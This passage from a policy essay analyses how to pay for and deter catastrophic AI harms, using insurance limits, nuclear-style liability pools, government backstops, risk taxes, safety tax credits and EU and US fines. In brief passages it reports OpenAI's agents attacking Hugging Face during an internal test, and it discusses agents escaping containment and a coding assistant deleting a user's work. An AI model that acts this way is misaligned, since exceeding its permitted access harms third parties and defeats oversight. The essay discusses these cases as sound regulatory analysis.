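In its prospectus, Anthropic says that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An article in National Law Review quotes a further warning that Anthropic may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, and could suffer large uninsured losses. In the summary of risks, Anthropic also says that its insurance and contractual protections "may be insufficient", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

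Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that investors cannot later complain that nobody warned them. These warnings are therefore weak evidence by themselves, but they match what brokers and insurers say. Bloomberg Law reports that investors still ordered far more shares than were on offer. Shareholders can lose only what they paid, so they have little reason to worry about the uninsured part of a catastrophe.

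Anthropic has far more money of its own than any insurance policy it could buy would pay out. Mowshowitz quotes the prospectus as reporting $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved the share offering on November 18, and Anthropic (2026) announced the same day that it was selling about 956 million new shares at $83 each, or about $79 billion before fees. Added to the June total, that makes about $211 billion, close to what victims can claim from the developer in the trillion-dollar example.

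On paper, this would cover the $142 billion loss from 10,000 deaths, which Anthropic's mid-2026 funding round alone could not have done. But the company raised the money to spend it, and Mowshowitz quotes a report that it owes cloud suppliers around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. If an accident happened in 2028, much less than $211 billion might be left for the victims.

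### Twenty billion dollars of cover

Suppose the law made the developer with $200 billion buy another $20 billion of insurance, about the most that Trout thinks commercial insurers could supply. Victims could then collect $220 billion. Moving from basic to full safeguards would save the developer $600 million a year in expected damages and $60 million in premiums, but it would still cost $1.5 billion, so the developer would stay with basic safeguards.

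Full safeguards pay for themselves only if the developer and its insurers together stand to lose $500 billion. The insurance policy would have to cover $300 billion of that, which is fifteen times Trout's figure for the whole market and 6,000 times Munich Re's limit.

An insurer could instead make full safeguards a condition of the policy, and if insurance were mandatory, the developer could not operate without it. But the insurer has only $20 billion at stake. Full safeguards would reduce its expected claims by $60 million a year, so it has even less reason than the developer to demand $1.5 billion of spending. Trout acknowledges that insurers care only about the part of a loss they would have to pay.

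Compulsory insurance is therefore best suited to accidents that cost up to about $20 billion, at developers that could not pay that much themselves. It might also help at richer developers that underestimate such accidents. The rest of the industry or the government would have to pay for larger losses.

### How nuclear power pays for accidents

The American nuclear industry has combined all of these sources. Power companies and insurers made it clear in the 1950s that they would not go ahead unless the government shared the risk, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The government originally promised to pay part of the damages. It later withdrew that promise for commercial reactors in stages and made the industry carry more of the cost, because of concern about moral hazard. The act now works in three tiers:

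1. The operator of each large plant buys $500 million of private liability insurance for the site.
2. If the damage exceeds that, every operator in the country pays up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments. The 95 or so reactors would provide about $15 billion.
3. If the damage exceeds both tiers, the operators' liability ends. Congress has undertaken to consider further help for the victims but has not committed itself to an amount.

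About $15.5 billion is therefore available for any one accident. The second tier costs operators very little until it is needed, and it gives each of them a reason to care about the others' safety. But the charge does not depend on how safe a reactor is, so the operator responsible for the accident would pay the same $158 million per reactor as the most careful operator in the country. That operator would also lose a plant worth billions of dollars. An AI developer would often avoid a comparable loss, because it could run a corrected model on the same chips.

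The scheme also depends on having many reactors. Five AI developers could match its $15 billion by promising $3 billion each, but they would need to promise $160 billion each to cover the $800 billion that the developer in the trillion-dollar example cannot pay. Friedman's proposal to send the unpaid bill to competitors would require sums of that size. The nuclear industry's cap on liability would be a poor model for AI, because a legal limit weakens incentives much as limited assets do.

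### Free and priced backstops

Hindustan Times reports that some people in the industry have asked the US government to back AI developers' liabilities. Trout argues that an explicit promise can be better than a vague expectation of rescue if companies must give something in return. The Price-Anderson Act and the federal terrorism insurance programme both led private companies to buy or sell more cover than they otherwise would have.

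Neither programme has charged accurately for risk. The terrorism programme recovers money from the industry only after an attack, at an essentially flat rate, and Trout cites evidence that it has made insurers less careful than similar programmes in other developed countries have. The federal flood insurance programme tries to set premiums by risk, but has had trouble setting them correctly and covering its costs.

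The next table shows why it matters what the government charges for a backstop. It gives the developer's total yearly cost under strict liability when the government promises to pay the $800 billion that the developer cannot. It compares three charges for that promise: nothing, a flat fee of $1 billion a year, and a fee equal to the promise's expected cost.

| Safeguards | Free backstop | Flat fee | Fee based on risk |
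|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Basic | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Full | $2.4 billion | $3.4 billion | $4.0 billion |

The developer chooses basic safeguards if the backstop is free or has a flat fee. Victims are better off than without the backstop, because the government pays them, but the accident is just as likely. The risk-based fee makes full safeguards the cheapest choice. It would also lead the developer to withdraw a model that earns only $3 billion a year.

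The government would not have to measure the risk exactly. Moving to full safeguards costs the developer $0.9 billion a year more than it saves in damages, so the fee has to fall by more than that to change its decision. An accurate fee would fall by $2.4 billion, from $4 billion to $1.6 billion, so an agency that recognised only 40% of the true improvement would still lower the fee enough. If it could not tell the two sets of safeguards apart, it would in effect charge a flat fee.

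Trout proposed a backstop of this kind in an earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). Developers would have to take part and pay fees based on risk estimates from a panel of experts, including developers' own staff. To encourage honesty when nobody can check the answers, the experts would be paid more for answers that turn out to be more common than the panel predicted. The fees would help fund safety research.

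Developers' staff know the most about their models, but they would also benefit from lower fees. Five companies with the same interest might all underestimate the risk, and a scoring method that compares answers with one another would have difficulty detecting this shared bias. The government would need enough independent experts on the panel to outweigh the developers' staff.

A fee can be charged in advance even for the risk of disasters that would leave no court or claimant, because it does not depend on anyone being able to sue. In those cases, the government's promise to compensate victims is worthless, and the fee works as a tax on risk.

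## Safety rules, risk taxes and subsidies

A government can set safety rules or charge for risk before an accident happens, but a court has to wait for one. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) named four factors that determine which approach works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

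### Rules or lawsuits

Liability usually has an advantage over safety rules because it leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which knows what its safeguards cost and how its model behaved in tests. An official without that knowledge may demand the wrong precaution. The advantage is smaller for catastrophes, because developers cannot estimate those risks well either. Governments may also know things that developers don't. For example, an intelligence agency probably has a better idea of how many groups are trying to make a biological weapon.

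Safety rules have an advantage over liability because a developer has to obey them even if it could never pay for an accident, or if nobody could trace the harm to its model and sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability because they consider an "enormous" bill unfair, and that a final judgment can come years or decades after the claim.

Liability normally costs less to run than inspection, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors must check careful companies as well as careless ones. That is a strong argument for liability when there are millions of drivers to check, but there are only a few frontier developers. If an agency spent $100 million a year inspecting five of them, the cost would be $20 million per developer. By comparison, moving one developer from basic to full safeguards in the trillion-dollar example saves society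 $1.5 billion a year.

The case for rules is therefore strong for catastrophes that harm third parties. It is much weaker for a coding assistant that deletes a subscriber's work, because the victim knows who is responsible and the developer can easily pay for the damage.

### One rule for different developers

A second paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), sets out the main weakness of rules. The regulator in the model cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, suited to a company of average danger.

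Suppose the developer in the trillion-dollar example has a competitor whose model could do only $300 billion of harm. The safeguards cost the same and reduce the chance of harm by the same amount. Basic safeguards are best for the competitor, because full safeguards would cost another $1.5 billion a year but prevent only another $0.9 billion of expected harm. The table shows the yearly cost to society, counting safeguards and expected harm.

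| | $1 trillion model | $300 billion model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | Full: $4.0 billion | Basic: $2.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Strict liability, $200 billion in assets each | Basic: $5.5 billion | Basic: $2.0 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Rule requiring full safeguards | Full: $4.0 billion | Full: $2.6 billion | $6.6 billion |

The rule wastes $0.6 billion on the less dangerous model but still does better than liability. If both developers could pay for all the harm, strict liability would do better than the rule and achieve the best outcome.

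Shavell finds that it is usually best to combine a safety rule with liability. The rule sets a minimum, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies above it, so the minimum can be lower than if the rule stood alone. But when companies can pay for only a small part of the harm, liability adds nothing to the rule. That is the case here, because no developer with $200 billion goes beyond basic safeguards on its own. Legislators who think victims can always sue might relax a rule in the cases where lawsuits achieve the least.

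A rule also needs a penalty. The developer would save $0.9 billion a year by stopping at basic safeguards, so if inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $1.8 billion to deter it. A penalty for omitting a safeguard can therefore be much smaller than the harm. The developer can afford a fine of that size, though it could never pay $1 trillion.

### Taxing the harm that nobody will pay for

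In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2010) recommends full liability plus a tax equal to the expected harm that liability misses. His model concerns companies that escape lawsuits, but the same reasoning applies to companies that can't pay. In the trillion-dollar example, the tax would equal the risk-based fee for a government backstop: $8 billion a year with no safeguards, $4 billion with basic ones and $1.6 billion with full ones. Like the fee, the tax would lead the developer to choose full safeguards.

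A subsidy can have the same effect on safeguards. Full safeguards cost the developer $0.9 billion a year more than basic ones, after subtracting the damages they save, so a subsidy above that amount would lead it to adopt them. The next table compares a rule, a tax and a $1 billion subsidy, assuming as before that the model earns $3 billion a year.

| | Rule requiring full safeguards | Tax on unpaid harm | Subsidy for full safeguards |
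|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's yearly cost with full safeguards | $2.4 billion | $4.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Profit or loss | $0.6 billion profit | $1.0 billion loss | $1.6 billion profit |
| What the developer does | Keeps the model running | Withdraws the model | Keeps the model running |

Taxpayers fund the subsidy, while the developer pays the tax and passes on what it can to customers. Of the three policies, only the tax leads the developer to withdraw a model that costs society more than it is worth. If the model earned $5 billion, the developer would keep it on the market and the government would collect $1.6 billion a year. The subsidy also goes to companies that don't need it. A developer with $600 billion to lose would buy full safeguards even without the $1 billion subsidy.

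The tax works only if the developer can lower it by taking more care. In Shavell's model, a tax that doesn't depend on precautions leads to no precautions. A flat tax on training compute, for instance, would leave the developer with only basic safeguards, just as a flat backstop fee would. It could still discourage training, but the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that the revenue from such a tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient. A tax on each use of a model would apply to harmless uses as well as harmful ones.

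Shavell expects taxes to work best against air pollution, where each ton of a pollutant does similar harm and victims can rarely prove its source. He expects liability to work better for oil spills and crane accidents, because the danger depends heavily on precautions. Frontier AI resembles both because its harm can be hard to trace and precautions make a large difference.

### How to measure the risk

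A regulator could start with a high estimate of risk and make the developer prove it deserves a lower tax. In the example, the regulator might assume a yearly risk of 0.5% for every frontier developer and bill each one $4 billion. A developer that showed its full safeguards cut the risk to 0.2% would save $2.4 billion. The developer knows the most about its model, and this gives it a reason to share that knowledge, but also to exaggerate how safe the model is.

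Independent testers could check a firm's claims by trying to bypass the safeguards, break out of a sealed test environment or steal the model. Reports of accidents and near misses would show whether safeguards that passed these tests also worked in practice. Officials could then assign standard reductions to precautions that had proved effective. As with the backstop fee, they would not have to measure the overall risk exactly.

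A law cannot yet assume that reliable tests exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on prerequisites that the blueprint does not state.

Another problem, analysed in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), is that developers and regulators may disagree about the risk. If a developer puts the chance of harm at 0.05% and the regulator puts it at 0.5%, the developer will treat a charge payable after an accident as if it were a tenth as large. Charging in advance, based on the regulator's estimate, can lead to the right decision about full release, but it may encourage too much experimentation beforehand.

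Their solution is for the regulator to decide in two stages. It first either approves a model or requires a trial with a set number of users. After a trial, it either allows full release or withdraws the model. Britain's financial regulator has let companies test new products on limited groups of customers since 2015, and more than 50 other financial regulators have adopted the approach.

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) reach the related conclusion that when a regulator doesn't know what a developer might learn during its research, the safest policy is to leave extra research untaxed up to a hard limit. The developer then responds to what it discovers and not to the tax.

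Both proposals suit harms that become apparent gradually. They offer less reassurance about an AI agent that might escape, because the harm from a trial then does not depend on how many people take part. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test that involved no customers. A regulator would therefore have to check containment before the trial began.

### Slower adoption while the harms become clear

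Society can also learn about a technology's harms over time. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which many industries can adopt a new technology while its harms are still uncertain. In the model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, slowly at first and faster later.

Suppose that using a technology everywhere for a year would earn society $10 billion but carry a 20% chance of causing $100 billion of irreversible damage. If waiting a year would reveal whether the technology is harmful, the delay would cost society $10 billion but avoid $20 billion of expected damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, if the damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, the faster a technology raises productivity, the more slowly society should adopt it.

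In the model, companies adopt AI too quickly when they don't bear all the damage it causes. Applying the same policy to every industry helps but does not generally fix this. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the best outcome may come from combining a tax on machine learning with limits on its use in particular industries.

The argument weakens if people learn about the harm mainly by using the technology. In the example, a year of waiting would then cost $10 billion, and society would learn nothing from it. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Gans (2024) argues on these grounds that faster adoption may be better, provided society can reverse it. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but the case for waiting is stronger for a model that anyone can download, because the company cannot recall it.

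### Tax credits for safety work

American politics currently favours rewards over taxes and rules. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue in *Racing to Safety* that tax credits can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable, so lawmakers who fear losing a race with China could still support them. They propose a credit for safety research, another for customers who buy secure AI products, and a way to take benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. A draft that Narotzki reviewed also included tax surcharges for preventable risks.

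Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25% tax credit for security research and responsible development, available to developers whose spending exceeds the previous year's. Developers would have to publish their findings, with sensitive details removed, and maintain a public safety policy. The credit would expire after ten years.

A 25% credit is too small to close the gap in the trillion-dollar example, even if it covered the running cost of safeguards. Moving to full safeguards costs $1.5 billion a year, so the credit would be worth $375 million, but the developer needs $900 million, which would take a 60% credit. The earlier research project, which cost $100 million and spared each of five developers $40 million of losses, also needs a 60% credit before one developer would pay for it alone.

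Much of the money could go to work that developers would have done anyway. If Anthropic spends about $720 million a year on compute for safety, as the earlier estimate suggests, a 25% credit on all of it would cost taxpayers $180 million. A rule that safety spending must exceed last year's would exclude little of this spending, because the company's total compute bill is rising so fast.

In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) answers that credits can redirect money even at rich companies. He argues that the American tax credit for rare-disease drugs did this by changing where drug companies spent their next dollar. He also notes that OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but later left the team with only 1% to 2%.

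He thinks the most serious objection is relabelling, in which a developer describes ordinary research as safety work. He replies that developers already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would make no economic sense. But a developer can relabel without diverting anything, by claiming the credit for work it was already doing. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. A 25% credit would give it a reason to count that work as safety. Arbel and Eyal-Cohen propose audits to deal with this, and preventing relabelling would depend mostly on those audits.

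The credit for customers might take 10% off the price of using a certified model. It could cover the $0.9 billion gap only for a developer that sold at least $9 billion a year of certified services and could raise its prices by the full amount of the credit. The certificate would also have to require protection for outsiders, since customers will otherwise choose among certified products based on their own interests. Unlike the research credit, the customer credit would reach foreign developers who sell to Americans.

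Taking subsidies back after an accident does little to encourage safety if the accident has already bankrupted the developer. Surcharges for omitted precautions work better because they are charged before an accident happens.

Subsidies can also make a race more dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds that subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, but that subsidising one only somewhat more safety-conscious can often be harmful. The race model described earlier suggests a possible reason. If the subsidy helps a slightly more careful developer catch up with the leader, the leader has less room to take care without losing the race.

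### Fines compared with the cost of safeguards

The largest fines for frontier developers are in the European Union's AI Act. A company that breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models can face a fine of 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue in the second half of 2026 only matches that of the first half, 3% of the year's total will be about $980 million.

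The maximum fine is large enough to matter for some precautions. Anthropic's newer classifiers cost roughly $60 million a year. If the act required them, a 6% yearly chance of the maximum fine would make them worth keeping. The first version cost about $1.4 billion a year, so even a certain fine would have been cheaper than complying. The developer in the trillion-dollar example saves $0.9 billion by skipping full safeguards. If it had Anthropic's revenue, it would need to expect about a 92% chance of the maximum fine every year for those safeguards to be worth the money.

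American penalties are far smaller. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic takes in $3 million in less than an hour. Penalties of this size may be enough to make a developer publish a document or report an accident, but they would not stop it from dropping a $60 million safeguard promised in its safety framework unless a court counted many separate violations.

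Illinois's SB 315 focuses on audits. An audit makes a large fine more effective by raising the chance that someone discovers a violation, but a $1 million fine does little even if discovery is certain. The audit may matter more for what customers, insurers and courts learn from it. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, instead offered developers a defence against some lawsuits if they were certified by state-approved private bodies. As with Ball's similar proposal, that protection gives a developer little reason to buy expensive safeguards if it can pay for only a small part of the harm it might cause.

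The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, which can cost a company much more than a fine. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU (a share made up for illustration), losing that market would cost the company about $540 million in revenue a month. The threat is believable only if European businesses can manage without the model, because its withdrawal would hurt them too.

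When a firm breaks a safety law, its victims can also find it easier to win in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat breaking a statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm. A violation that carries a $1 million penalty could therefore lead to far larger damages.

Reporting duties give regulators information they can act on. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company informed the EU's AI Office as well as the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The article contrasts this with recent assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such incidents.

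### Capture, paperwork and small companies

Developers may influence the officials who regulate them, especially officials who rely on the developers' expertise. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Callander and Li showing that competition can worsen this dependence by weakening regulators' ability to get reliable information from companies. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts are harder to influence because they are numerous and spread across the states. That is a good reason to keep liability alongside regulation, although companies can also lobby legislatures to limit lawsuits.

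Rules can also produce paperwork without improving safety. A developer that only has to write a safety plan may write a good one and do little to carry it out. Regulators can respond by testing the safeguards themselves, and courts can find a company negligent even if it followed every rule.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that companies that meet a safety standard should sometimes be immune from lawsuits, because courts' mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable and this discourages useful activity. As evidence of this effect, Gans mentions that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Immunity is most attractive when a standard already covers the main dangers, which no standard for frontier AI can yet be said to do.

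Small companies suffer most from rules with fixed costs. A $10 million compliance bill would be trivial for Anthropic but ruinous for many start-ups. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating developers rather than individual models, with a trigger such as a developer's total yearly spending on AI research or compute. This would spare most small companies and also cover activities such as protecting secret algorithms and watching for sabotage by insiders. SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But small companies have the least to lose in an accident, so legislators would need to lower the threshold if dangerous models became cheap to build.

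### How a weak rule can lower safety

A rule can make products less safe if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical use. Both can make the product safer, which customers will pay for, and they share the revenue.

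In a simple version with invented numbers, each unit of safety brings in $4 million, which the two companies split equally. Each company's cost, in millions of dollars, is the square of the number of units it adds.

| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | $3 million | $3 million |
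| 1.6 from the specialist's product | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | $3.2 million | $0.64 million |
| 1.2 from the developer's model and 2.4 from the specialist's product | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | $3.36 million | $3.36 million |

Without a rule, the specialist adds one unit whatever the developer does, so the developer has to add its own unit to get a safer product. If a rule requires the specialist to bring the product up to at least 1.6, the developer can add nothing, because the specialist will have to reach the minimum by itself and can still make a small profit. The developer gains, the specialist loses most of its profit, and the product is less safe than without the rule.

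Setting a minimum safety level for both companies solves the problem and makes both better off. Each would gain from a safer product if the other also did more, but without the rule neither can rely on the other to do so. Tsoy models competition and bargaining in more detail and finds no such backfiring.

Laufer and colleagues' result is a reason not to regulate only the hospitals, banks and other businesses that use AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid this by placing duties on frontier developers. However, the result concerns minimum levels of safety, and those two laws mostly let developers set their own.
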